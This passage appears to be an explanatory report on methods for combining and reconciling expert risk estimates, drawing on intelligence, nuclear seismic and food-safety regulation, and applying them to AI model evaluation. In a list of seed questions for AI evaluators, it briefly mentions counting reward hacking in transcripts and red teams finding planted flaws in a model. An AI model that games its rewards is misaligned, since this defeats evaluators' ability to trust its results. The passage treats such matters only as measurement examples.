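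If we combine probabilities by taking their geometric mean, the results for an event and its opposite may not add up to 100%. Colson and Cooke (2017) note in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that the geometric mean of 1% and 99% is about 10%. Two people who give an event those probabilities must give its opposite 99% and 1%, so the geometric mean for the opposite is also about 10%, and the two results add up to only about 20%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 50% for each.

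Some statisticians also favour geometric averaging because it gives the same answer whether people learn something new before or after they combine their estimates. Suppose a test result is five times as likely if the disaster is coming as if it is not. The geometric mean of odds rises to 7.3% either way. The arithmetic mean becomes 28% if each assessor updates first, and 36% if they average first. A defender of the arithmetic mean can reply that the group should also shift weight towards the assessor who had thought the result more likely, in which case both orders give 36%.

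The median can differ from the mean only when there are at least three assessors. It protects against a single wild guess or deliberate exaggeration, but it also ignores a lone assessor who has noticed something the others missed. It is a sensible default for a large panel whose members the organiser can't easily question.

If all the defensible rules for combining the probabilities lead to the same decision, the parties don't have to choose between them. Otherwise, they should agree on a rule before they see the estimates, just as they should agree on the wording of a threshold beforehand.

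### The search for bin Laden

In spring 2011, US officials had to judge whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. By the accounts that Friedman and Zeckhauser cite, the head of the CIA team on the case told President Obama the chance was 95%. The agency's deputy director of intelligence, Michael Morell, said 60%. Most people put it at about 80%, and some went as low as 40% or even 30%. Obama complained that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about 50/50.

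The estimates did not support that conclusion. The mean of 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% is 69%, the median is 70%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 75%. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that Obama gave the low estimates too much weight, either out of caution or because people tend to fall back on 50% when a question seems complicated. They argue that a decision-maker should apply caution when judging how bad a failed raid would be, not when judging whether bin Laden was there.

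The lowest estimate came from a red team whose job was to doubt the evidence, so Friedman and Zeckhauser would discount it. The mean of the other three is 78%. Bin Laden was in the compound, but that one outcome favours 69% over 50% by odds of only about 1.4 to 1.

Obama mistook disagreement about the strength of the evidence for a lack of evidence. A developer would make the same mistake if it heard estimates of 1%, 5% and 20%, decided that nobody knew, and carried on as if the risk were zero.

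A single probability leaves out how soon it might change, so Friedman and Zeckhauser want analysts to report an estimate's "responsiveness" as well. Two teams might both see a 70% chance that bin Laden is at a suspected hideout. One has exhausted its sources and expects its estimate to be between 60% and 80% in a month. The other sees a 35% chance of confirming by then that he is there, a 15% chance of ruling it out, and a 50% chance of learning nothing. Waiting is much more valuable for the second team.

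### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known way to weight experts by performance. In his "classical model", experts first answer seed questions, usually 10 to 15, about facts in their field that they don't know but the organisers can check. For example, how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in the United States in 2016? (The answer is 200.) Each expert gives three figures, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

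The organisers then score each expert on calibration and information. Calibration depends on where the true answers fall relative to the expert's ranges. Over 20 questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should have one true answer below the lowest figure, nine in each of the two middle ranges, and one above the highest figure. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The information score measures how concentrated the expert's estimates are, so narrower ranges generally score higher.

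An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. In this invented example, the last expert gives very precise answers but is often wrong.

| Expert | True answers in each range, lowest to highest | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 9, 9, 1 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 35% |
| B | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 64% |
| C | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 3.0 | 1% |

In the usual version, the organisers also set a minimum calibration score and give no weight to anyone below it, which would exclude expert C. They then use the weights to average the experts' full probability distributions on the questions that matter.

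A common mistake is to average the lower and upper limits of the experts' ranges instead of averaging their probability distributions. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of two experts whose 90% ranges are 0 to 1 and 10 to 11. Averaging the limits gives a narrow range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely to contain the truth. Averaging the distributions spreads the probability over both original ranges.

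### Does weighting by performance work?

Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. This is a good reason to check experts before trusting them.

In all but one of those studies, performance weights did better than equal weights on the seed questions. But the organisers had used the same questions to set the weights, which gave performance weights an unfair advantage. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights on 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

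In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), the decision analyst Robert Clemen tested how well Cooke's model performed on questions that weren't used to set its weights. He removed one seed question at a time, reset the weights and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, and they would do at least that well by chance about one time in five. Clemen compared equal weighting to an index fund, which stock-market experts never seem able to beat.

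Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that removing one question at a time penalises performance weights unfairly. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. The two experts deserve equal weight. If an analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert looks better and gets four times the second's weight. The combined forecast for the missing toss is then 68% heads, even though it landed tails. Removing one of the heads likewise produces a forecast of 68% tails.

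Cooke's objection is sound. He instead split each of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other, and performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Each study supplied two comparisons, so the 26 were not independent, but the later tests on more studies support the same conclusion.

The measure used to pick the winner is more debatable. The tests multiplied calibration by information, as the model does. On calibration alone, equal weights did slightly better on the test questions in the 49 studies, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Performance weights won on the combined score because they gave narrower ranges. Someone who mainly worries about unpleasant surprises might reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights give.

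Most of the improvement in best guesses came from a simpler step than performance weighting, which was averaging the experts' full distributions instead of just their middle figures. Cooke and colleagues found that averaging the middle figures produced a typical error 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as averaging the full distributions with equal weights did. Performance weighting was therefore a fairly small improvement over equal weighting of the full distributions.

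Another limitation of weighting by calibration is that it could penalise an evaluator who separates dangerous models from safe ones perfectly but gives percentages that are too cautious. Cooke gives an example in which two forecasters each state the chance of rain on 1,000 days. When the first says 15%, it rains on 15% of those days, and the same holds for every other figure. For the second, it never rains after a forecast below 50% and always rains after one above 50%. Cooke considers the second forecaster wildly inaccurate and objects to a rival scoring rule that prefers this forecaster, but someone deciding whether to take an umbrella would do better with the second.

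A separate team, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), got a more modest result in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, which applied Cooke's model to forecasts about the Great Barrier Reef. Performance weights gave narrower ranges than equal weights with about the same calibration, but the team tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them. They warned that improvement elsewhere was not guaranteed. Good seed questions take time to write, and equal weights are a reasonable choice when nobody can write them.

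### Seed questions for AI evaluators

Hemming and colleagues advise that seed questions should draw on the same knowledge as the real ones, use the same format, and preferably concern the future. They should be neither easy to guess nor impossibly hard, and at least two specialists should review them. For AI evaluators, an organiser could ask:

- What percentage of 200 unpublished hacking tasks will this model complete with a budget of 50 million tokens?
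- In a laboratory trial that ends next month, how many percentage points more often will novices succeed with the model than without it?
- Of 40 flaws planted in a copy of the model, how many will a red team find in two weeks?
- In 500 transcripts, how many cases of reward hacking will human reviewers find?

Hemming and colleagues struggled to find questions about the reef that would be answered within three to six months. AI evaluators can often get answers in days. They can also use experiments that are already running, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with a laboratory trial of novices.

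The organiser should choose questions that cover a range of models and subjects. If all the questions concern one model and that model turns out to be unusually capable, a good evaluator may get most of them wrong for that single reason, but Cooke's calibration score counts each miss as separate evidence. The organiser should also exclude questions whose answers a developer's staff already know.

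A good record on questions with known answers is little help in deciding who is right about catastrophe, as was the case in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Performance weights are therefore safer to use for measurable steps in a risk model, such as a novice's success rate with AI, than for the overall probability of disaster.

### Delphi and IDEA

Before combining the estimates, organisers also have to decide whether the experts should discuss them. The Delphi method, which dates from the mid-twentieth century, lets experts exchange views without meeting. Each expert answers privately, the organiser sends everyone a summary without names, and the experts revise their answers, often over several rounds. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's main principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction.

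The IDEA protocol is a newer version that adds a discussion. Its name stands for its four steps:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the material and makes a private estimate, with reasons.
2. Discuss: the experts see one another's estimates and talk about why they differ.
3. Estimate: each makes a second private estimate, which may be the same as the first.
4. Aggregate: the organiser combines the second estimates, usually with equal weights.

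For each quantity, experts usually give the lowest and highest plausible values, their best estimate, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the limits. People who choose their own confidence level tend to be less overconfident than people who must give a range for a fixed level, such as 90%. The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree at the end.

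The reef forecasts are a direct test of IDEA's accuracy. Fifty-eight experts in eight groups answered 13 questions by email about what future monitoring would find, such as how much coral would bleach at a particular reef. Hemming and colleagues report that the discussion improved the final judgments and that the group averages were often more accurate than the typical member's judgments. Some individuals did better than their group, but nobody could have identified them in advance from their credentials. Averaging the answers of the British intelligence analysts in the 2018 tribe experiment also improved accuracy.

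Some researchers now fill Delphi panels with language models. *Scalable Delphi* cites a 2024 study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's but were biased upwards. A larger panel won't remove a bias that all its members share, and copies of one model are especially likely to share biases.

### From a hacking test to a probability

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, used IDEA to turn scores on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, into risk estimates. They told cybersecurity experts that a criminal group had a 25% chance of creating working malware without AI. The experts then estimated the group's chance if it had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. They did this for five tasks, which the fastest human teams had solved in times ranging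 from 7 minutes to five and a half hours.

The experts estimated that the models of the time would raise the chance to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. Those models are long obsolete, but the study shows how discussion can affect estimates. The experts worked in two groups, and these are their individual estimates for the fourth task, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours.

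| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40%, 55%, 60% | 55%, 60%, 60% |
| Group B | 32%, 35% | 33%, 33% |

The experts moved closer to the others in their group, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. Group A thought that a model able to solve such hard problems would help criminals who lacked technical skill. Group B thought that tidy puzzles were weak evidence about real malware, which involves many connected problems. With five people, this pattern could easily be due to chance, but an organiser who had run only group A would have seen three experts agree on about 60% and might have been much too confident in that figure.

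The choice of rule hardly matters here. For the five final estimates, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds are both 48%, and the median is 55%. Combining the estimates can't show whether Cybench is a good guide to real attacks, so Murray and colleagues recommend research on that question, such as uplift studies, instead of more puzzles.

A later study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applied IDEA with nine experts to whole attack scenarios. One ransomware scenario had ten uncertain quantities and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates of four numbers each, or 200 numbers in total. Tired experts may not think carefully about the last of them.

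### When not to combine

Averaging is a mistake if the assessors answered different questions, for example if one assessed a model without safeguards and the other assessed the public product. The difference may be hard to notice. Some of the experts in the Cybench study assumed the model could solve a task every time, while others may have assumed it could do so only once. Murray and colleagues excluded two experts who had misread the question.

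Estimates based on the same evidence should not be counted as independent. Suppose five organisations read a developer's test results and each put a risk at 1%, while a sixth runs its own test and says 20%. The mean of the six is about 4%, but five of the estimates depend on the same results, so a single error there could affect all five. Combining those five into one estimate first gives a mean of 10.5%. Neither figure is clearly right, and finding out why the two tests differ would be more useful than either.

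Averaging can also go wrong when the assessors have different evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both start with a 5% chance that a country will attack its neighbour. One learns of secret arms imports and raises the estimate to 30%, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises it to 40%. Someone who knew both facts should be more worried than either analyst. If the two facts are independent pieces of evidence, Bayes' rule gives about 84%, far above the average of 35%. The analysts should share what they know and estimate again.

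An assessor who has made a demonstrable mistake should correct it before anyone averages the estimates. Suppose the 20% in the first example came from a spreadsheet with a misplaced decimal point, and the correct figure is 2%. The mean of the original estimates is about 10%, but the corrected mean is about 1%, which is below the 2% at which the safeguard was worth buying. Publishing only the combined figure makes such mistakes harder to find, so the organiser should also publish the individual estimates and the reasons for them beside it.

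## How have regulators in other fields handled rival risk assessments?

Regulators often receive complete assessments from organisations that don't accept each other's methods or evidence. Averaging the results would hide why they differ. Four procedures address this problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) helped to develop one for conflicting earthquake studies and has another for dissent among its own staff. European Union law provides a third for scientific agencies that disagree, and the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a fourth, the "science court". All four have been better at showing why assessors disagree than at getting them to agree.

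### Two earthquake studies of the same plants

In 1989, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which works for the US government, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the utilities fund, both published estimates of earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the eastern United States. Both studies estimated the yearly probability that shaking at a site would exceed a given level. To do this, they combined a model of where, how often and how strongly earthquakes occur with a model of how the shaking spreads. Large earthquakes are rare there, so both studies relied heavily on expert judgment.

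The two studies produced very different average hazards for the same sites, and later NRC guidance notes that the experts within each study also differed significantly. *Implementation of the SSHAC Guidelines for Level 3 and 4 PSHAs* (Hanks, Abrahamson and colleagues, 2009), which reviews the episode, attributes the gap mainly to how each study questioned its experts and combined their answers. One Livermore expert's model predicted much stronger shaking than the others did, and it had a large effect on the average, as a single high estimate can when the others are tiny.

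Livermore improved its treatment of uncertainty in 1993. The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI also sponsored the seven-member Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out why the studies differed and how to do such studies better. Engineers still call its 1997 recommendations the SSHAC guidelines.

### Proponents, evaluators and integrators

The SSHAC guidelines separate three jobs that members of an expert panel often do all at once:

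- A proponent argues for a particular model, usually one they developed.
- An evaluator examines all the credible models and judges how much weight each deserves.
- An integrator makes sure the evaluators know what they need to know, and takes responsibility for the final result.

The evaluators' task is to represent "the center, body, and range of technical interpretations" that the wider technical community would hold if all its members had studied the same evidence. They are not supposed to reach a consensus or report their personal opinions. An evaluator who is sure that one model is right must still give some weight to a rival that informed colleagues would take seriously. The organisers therefore need people who can set their own opinions aside, but the panel's opinions don't have to mirror those of the field. Hanks and colleagues warn that experts who made their names by proving others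 wrong often make good proponents but poor evaluators.

The guidelines offer four levels of study, which cost more as they become more thorough.

| Level | How the study works |
|---|---|
| 1 | An analyst reviews published work and estimates the range of defensible views |
| 2 | The analyst also talks to proponents of competing models |
| 3 | Proponents defend their models at workshops, where a single team questions them and then estimates the range |
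| 4 | Several evaluators or teams each estimate the range, and an integrator combines their estimates, preferably with equal weights |

In a Level 4 study, the evaluators start from a shared database and hear from the proponents. Each evaluator then builds a preliminary model, and the others challenge it. The analysts show the evaluators how much each assumption affects the calculated hazard, and the evaluators revise their models. A separate review panel watches the whole process so that it can object while there is still time to fix a problem.

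### What the earthquake studies cost and achieved

A Level 4 earthquake study of Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada, took four years and used 25 evaluators. A study of four Swiss nuclear plants also took four years, with 21 evaluators. EPRI chose Level 3 for a 2004 study partly to avoid the cost of Level 4, but that study took four years as well. Hanks and colleagues think such projects could go faster, because participants tended to work in short bursts and forget things during the long gaps between bursts.

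The results were also hard for outsiders to check. Analysts combine the models in a "logic tree", in which each branch is a possible assumption with a weight. Some trees had around 10²⁰ combinations of branches. Many branches barely affected the answer. Simplified versions made years later ran about 100 times faster, but the evaluators had not reviewed them.

The Yucca Mountain study also showed that a panel can accurately represent the uncertainty of a whole field and still produce an answer that may be physically impossible. When analysts extended the study to shaking with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 million, the calculated ground motions were extremely large. The Department of Energy then paid for a five-year programme that looked, among other things, for physical limits on how hard the ground can shake.

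Nobody has shown that a SSHAC study captures the range of informed opinion. To check, someone would have to repeat a study with different experts, and by 2009 nobody had. Hanks and four colleagues concede that a study's sponsors can prove only that they followed a structured, documented process. They are still convinced that the results are robust, though two of the five had served on the committee that wrote the guidelines and so were partly assessing their own work.

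Finding different experts would not be easy either. By their account, only five or six Americans were acknowledged leaders on ground motion, and the same people had appeared in one major study after another for 20 years or more. Two such studies may agree because the same people took part in both.

Experts and regulators have also disagreed about whether to record how experts' judgments change. NRC guidance for the nuclear waste programme asked for a record of each expert's first judgment and the reasons for any change. The Department of Energy didn't follow this guidance in a later study of volcanic hazard at Yucca Mountain, arguing that it would discourage experts from changing their minds. Hanks and colleagues agree with the department, and the concern is plausible. But without such a record, a reviewer can't tell whether an expert changed an estimate because of new evidence or because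 of a forceful colleague.

The clearest success is that the former rivals now share a model. The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI jointly sponsored a Level 3 study of earthquake sources in the central and eastern United States, which replaced EPRI's model from the 1980s. In March 2012, a year after the Fukushima disaster, the NRC asked every US nuclear plant to reassess its earthquake hazard, according to the NRC's *Implications of Updated Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Estimates*. Western plants, which the shared model did not cover, had to do their own Level 3 studies, according to a 2013 account from PNNL, a government laboratory that worked on one of them. The shared model can still be wrong, but critics can now dispute a particular branch of it instead of defending a rival overall estimate.

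### Was glyphosate a dispute about hazard or risk?

In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified the weedkiller glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic". In November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. People often explain the conflict by saying that IARC assesses hazard while EFSA assesses risk. *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002), the basic EU law on food safety, defines a hazard as something with the potential to harm health, whereas risk also depends on the harm's likelihood and severity. A chemical that causes cancer at enormous doses is a hazard but may pose almost no risk to someone who eats traces of it.

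The distinction between hazard and risk can reconcile IARC's conclusion with that of a 2016 panel of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency. The panel found that glyphosate was unlikely to pose a cancer risk through diet, although it could not rule out that very high doses cause cancer in mice. The distinction does not explain IARC's disagreement with the European assessment, EFSA's *Glyphosate*, because the announcement of that assessment states that the chemical is unlikely to pose "a carcinogenic hazard", so on this point both agencies were assessing hazard.

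However, IARC assessed glyphosate together with the products that contain it, while EFSA assessed glyphosate alone and left the products to national authorities. Some of these products damaged DNA in tests where pure glyphosate did not, probably because of their other ingredients. EFSA (2015) thought this difference in scope was the main reason the two bodies weighed the data differently.

IARC and EFSA also had different evidence from animals. IARC (2016) explained that it uses only public data, for transparency, so it relied on published summaries of the manufacturers' studies. EFSA read the full reports and had five additional studies that it considered valid, two on mice and three on rats. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017), a comparison by scientists who had worked on the European assessment, gives the details.

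The two bodies disagreed even about studies they had both used. One of these gave the following results for kidney tumours in male mice.

| Daily dose (mg per kg of body weight) | Mice with kidney tumours |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 49 |
| 157 | 0 of 49 |
| 814 | 1 of 50 |
| 4,841 | 3 of 50 |

IARC gave weight to the upward trend across the doses. The EU assessors objected that no single dose group differed significantly from the untreated mice. Both were right about the statistics. If glyphosate had no effect, the chance of a trend at least this strong would be about 3% by a standard test, which is below the usual 5% limit for significance. The chance of a difference at least as large as the one between the highest-dose group and the untreated mice would be about 32%. Whether the trend is significant also depends on the method, because an exact calculation gives about 6%.

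The EU assessors had other reasons for discounting the tumours. The highest dose was almost five times the recommended maximum for such studies and had made the mice ill, which can itself lead to tumours. But in one of the two extra mouse studies, kidney tumours again increased at a very high dose, and both studies showed an upward trend in a cancer of the immune system. The assessors also discounted these results, partly because studies at similar doses were inconsistent. EFSA's different conclusion therefore depended on its rules for weighing studies as well as on its larger set of studies.

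Both bodies had the same published evidence on humans. Some studies comparing people with and without lymphoma had found a link with glyphosate, but the only study that had followed a large group of people over time had not. IARC judged this to be "limited evidence" of cancer, a category used when chance or bias can't be ruled out, while most of the EU's experts thought it too weak even for that. Christopher Portier, who had contributed to IARC's assessment, defended its reading in *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate* (2016). He argued that the studies of lymphoma patients were of high quality and better suited to measuring exposure. The two bodies disagreed about what to infer from the same studies, which neither the distinction between hazard and risk nor access to secret data can explain.

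Neither IARC nor the EU is generally stricter than the other in classifying pesticides. Tarazona and colleagues found that the two had equivalent classifications for about half of the 53 pesticides both had assessed. The EU's classification was stricter for 14 and IARC's for 11.

### A meeting that failed over one word

EFSA and IARC planned to meet in early 2016 to clarify their differences. In a letter to Portier that January, EFSA's director, Bernhard Url, called IARC's work a "first screening assessment", according to Alberta Farmer Express' *EU food safety watchdog hits back in glyphosate safety row*. IARC's director, Christopher Wild, objected that "screening" made the work sound superficial and asked for corrections. On 12 February, Wild wrote that EFSA had not made the corrections that "would allow us to meet" (Wild, 2016, *Letter from Dr Wild to Bernhard Url*), but he invited EFSA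 to attend IARC's future evaluations.

Better access to data did not end the argument either. Portier later reanalysed the raw results of the animal studies and published a list of significant tumour findings. EFSA (2017) replied that the list omitted non-significant results and that the tests did not adjust for differences in survival. The first objection matters because an analyst who runs 100 tests on a harmless chemical can expect about five to be significant at the 5% level. Outsiders could take part in this argument only because they had the raw results. When the EU renewed its approval of glyphosate for ten years in 2023, IARC had not changed its classification.

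### Article 30: agree or explain

EU law already had a procedure for disputes like the one between EFSA and IARC. Article 30 of the food safety regulation originally required EFSA to look out for conflicts with other scientific bodies and to contact them early, so that both sides had all the relevant information. If a substantial conflict remained with an EU agency, a European Commission scientific committee or a national body, EFSA and that body had to resolve it or publish a joint document identifying the disputed issues and the uncertainties in the data. IARC was none of these, so it and EFSA were not obliged to write a joint explanation. The original wording of Article 30 survives in a British version of the law, *Section 3 Operation* (2019).

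The duty did apply in a dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics. In October 2011 the European Commission asked EFSA to examine a report by ANSES, the French food safety agency, that seemed to conflict with EFSA's own opinion. EFSA and ANSES (2011) published a joint report eight weeks later. FoodBev reported that ANSES had only identified hazards, whereas EFSA had carried out a full risk assessment, so the distinction between hazard and risk did matter in this case.

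The second dispute, over bisphenol A, was harder. In 2023 EFSA lowered the daily intake it considered safe by a factor of 20,000, to 0.2 billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) disagreed. The agencies met in November 2022, while EFSA's opinion was still a draft, and then wrote a joint report (EMA, 2023).

In the report, both agencies accepted that mice exposed to bisphenol A before birth had more of a certain type of immune cell. EFSA considered this increase harmful in itself, because other research linked the cells to inflammatory diseases. EMA wanted direct evidence that the increase led to disease. The agencies concluded that they could not agree on a safe amount because they had different purposes, methods and definitions of harm. The report shows exactly where they disagree, but it does not propose an experiment that would change either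 agency's mind.

EFSA also failed to agree with Germany's risk assessment institute, whose limit for bisphenol A was 1,000 times as high. The European Commission had to act with the scientific dispute unresolved, and in December 2024 it banned the chemical from most materials that touch food.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2457* (2025) rewrote Article 30. The duty to cooperate now extends beyond EU and national bodies, although an EU law can't compel an agency of the World Health Organization. Joint reports must now give the reasons for a disagreement, including differences in method. If EFSA and another EU body disagree about whether a chemical is hazardous, the Commission can ask the European Chemicals Agency to propose a classification, so there is a way to settle such disputes. The new article sets no deadline for joint reports, although *Amendments of Jutta PAULUS related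 to 2023/0455(COD)* had proposed six months.

Two other parts of the food safety law may do more to expose errors. In cases of serious controversy or conflicting results, the Commission can ask EFSA to commission new studies to verify the evidence. Companies must also tell EFSA which studies they are commissioning to support an application and when those studies will start. EFSA will not accept an application that omits one of these studies without a good reason, which makes it harder for companies to submit only the studies with reassuring results.

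### Dissent inside the nuclear regulator

The earthquake guidelines and Article 30 deal with disagreements between organisations. Since 1980 the NRC has also had a formal process for employees who think the agency has made a mistake. An employee who can't settle a matter informally may file a "differing professional opinion", which describes the agency's position, the objection to it and the possible consequences.

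A manager then appoints a panel, normally of three people who did not work on the disputed decision. The employee can suggest candidates for one place. The panel and the employee agree on a summary of the issues, and the panel then investigates and writes a report. A senior manager uses the report to make a written decision, which the employee can appeal to the top of the agency. NRC policy forbids retaliation. When the case is over, the NRC can publish the file, with sensitive information removed, if the employee wants it to.

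Another dispute about earthquakes concerned the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. In 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior resident inspector there, argued that the plant did not meet the terms of its licence. New research suggested that nearby faults could shake the plant harder than one of the earthquakes used in its design. The NRC rejected his argument and his appeal in 2014, holding that an earlier analysis of a stronger earthquake on a different fault already covered the shaking. The dispute was largely about which standard in the licence applied, so more measurements of the faults would not have settled it.

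In 1991 Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), objected to rules that let plants keep using cracked tubes in their steam generators. The agency's outside advisers did not report on the objection until 2001, a year after a tube failed at the Indian Point plant near New York. They found that several of Hopenfeld's concerns deserved more work, and the NRC added research on them to its plans. Hopenfeld did not get the rules withdrawn, but the objection exposed gaps in the agency's knowledge.

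It is hard to say how often the process changes an outcome. If an agency rejects an employee's main claim but accepts some recommendations, one person might count the case as a failure and another as a success. The published files are also a biased sample, because employees decide whether to make them public, and some disagreements end informally before anyone files an opinion.

The NRC appointed special panels to review the process in 1987, 1990 and 1994, and simplified it in 2004 by dropping a separate, less formal stage. A 2018 internal study of fear of reprisal found that some employees believed they had suffered for raising concerns. A ban on retaliation is hard to enforce when the harm is a missed promotion that a manager can explain some other way. The agency also judges objections to its own decisions, a structural weakness that the three-person panel reduces but does not remove.

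### A court for scientific facts

In 1967 Kantrowitz proposed an institution that would separate scientific questions from political ones, separate advocates from judges, who would come from outside the dispute, and publish its findings. A White House advisory group developed the idea in 1976 and recommended an experiment to test it.

The court would have worked roughly as follows:

1. A government agency chooses a dispute and appoints an advocate for each side.
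2. Each advocate writes a list of factual claims, without recommending a policy.
3. Each side accepts or challenges the other's claims, and a mediator tries to reduce the number in dispute.
4. The advocates argue over the remaining claims and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields.
5. The judges publish their view of each claim and how uncertain it is, and leave the policy decision to politicians.

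The third step may be the most useful. Suppose a developer claims that a model failed every task in a hacking test, that the test was a fair measure of its ability, and that the model is therefore safe to release. An opponent might accept the first claim and dispute the second. The judges would not consider the third claim, because whether a model is safe enough depends partly on how much risk is acceptable.

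The science court came closest to a full test in Minnesota in the late 1970s, when Governor Rudy Perpich proposed one on the health effects of a high-voltage power line that farmers were fighting. The farmers also wanted it to consider whether the line was needed and whether it should cross their land. Kantrowitz's court would have had to exclude those questions, although they were a large part of what angered the farmers. The two sides never agreed on terms. Kantrowitz later ran small experiments with the procedure at Dartmouth College, on missile defence, but no government adopted it.

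The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used a public board of inquiry to examine a dispute over the sweetener aspartame. In 1980 three outside scientists heard evidence from the manufacturer and its critics, and ruled separately on two scientific questions. They rejected the claim that aspartame would cause brain damage, but thought the animal studies had not ruled out brain tumours, and advised against approval until there were more tests. Less than a year later, in 1981, the head of the FDA overruled the board and approved aspartame. He read the existing studies differently, and also cited a new Japanese study that the board had not seen.

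Critics of the science court argued that facts and values are harder to separate than Kantrowitz assumed. Someone has to choose the questions, and a court that examined only a power line's health effects would have made the farmers' other objections look less important. A verdict might also give a provisional scientific opinion too much authority. Advocates have a reason to hide the weaknesses in their case, and a skilled one can make a poor argument persuasive. Neutral judges may be hard to find in a small field, and judges from other fields might miss technical mistakes.

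Kantrowitz could reply that politicians already hear from partisan experts, usually without cross-examination. This is a fair defence of holding a hearing, but a weaker defence of having judges issue a verdict. The two sides could narrow their dispute by exchanging written claims, even if no judge ruled on what was left.

### Who decides, and who has to answer

| Procedure | Who decides | Who sees the evidence | Is a written answer compulsory? |
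|---|---|---|---|
| SSHAC, Levels 3 and 4 | The integrator, drawing on the evaluators at Level 4 | The experts and peer reviewers, with a final report for others | Yes, but not for changes of mind along the way |
| Article 30 | The two bodies, if they can agree; otherwise officials decide what to do | Both bodies, while the public gets a joint report | Yes, if they can't agree |
| Differing professional opinion | A senior NRC manager, with an appeal to the top of the agency | The panel, and the public if the employee agrees | Yes |
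| Science court | Scientific judges on the facts, politicians on the policy | Both sides, the judges and the public | Yes |

AI developers and their reviewers could most easily copy the joint document under Article 30. EFSA and ANSES wrote one in only eight weeks, and it does not require either side to give in. If Anthropic and METR had written one in August 2026, it could have stated that the developer was using its best estimate of research speed while the reviewer was asking what it could confidently rule out. A joint document should also name a test that would change at least one side's mind, which the bisphenol A report did not do. Developers could also register their safety evaluations before running them, as food companies do, so that reviewers would notice if one were missing.

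The SSHAC division of labour also seems useful. A developer's researchers know their own tests best, so they make good proponents, but other people should be the evaluators. A four-year study would be too slow to help decide whether to release a model that will be replaced within months. It might suit a question that outlasts any one model, such as how well scores on hacking tests predict real attacks, though that evidence could go out of date faster than evidence about an earthquake fault.

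An internal dissent process like the NRC's would work less well at an AI company. The NRC gets most of its budget from fees paid by the companies it regulates, but it doesn't profit from its decisions, whereas a company may lose revenue if it upholds an employee's objection to a release. An appeal to someone outside the company would reduce that conflict of interest. All four procedures also depend on the people judging the dispute being able to see the evidence, and in AI the developer often controls access to it.

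## What must an AI company do today when an outside finding contradicts its own?

In most cases an AI company doesn't have to do anything. It can disagree with an outsider's adverse finding and release the model without publicly explaining why. The European Union's AI Office is the closest thing to a referee, because it can investigate and demand changes. No American law gives anyone that role, and the companies' own policies leave the decision to their executives and boards.

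### How often companies respond

For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues counted how often companies visibly act on outside findings. They gathered 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings in stages.

| Stage | Findings |
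|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse, about an identifiable model or developer, and a possible hazard by developers' own safety frameworks | 211 |
| Met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| No specific, proportionate and publicly documented company response | 154 |

A company's action counted as a response only if it was a specific and proportionate mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. Only 25 of the 179 findings (14%) got such a response.

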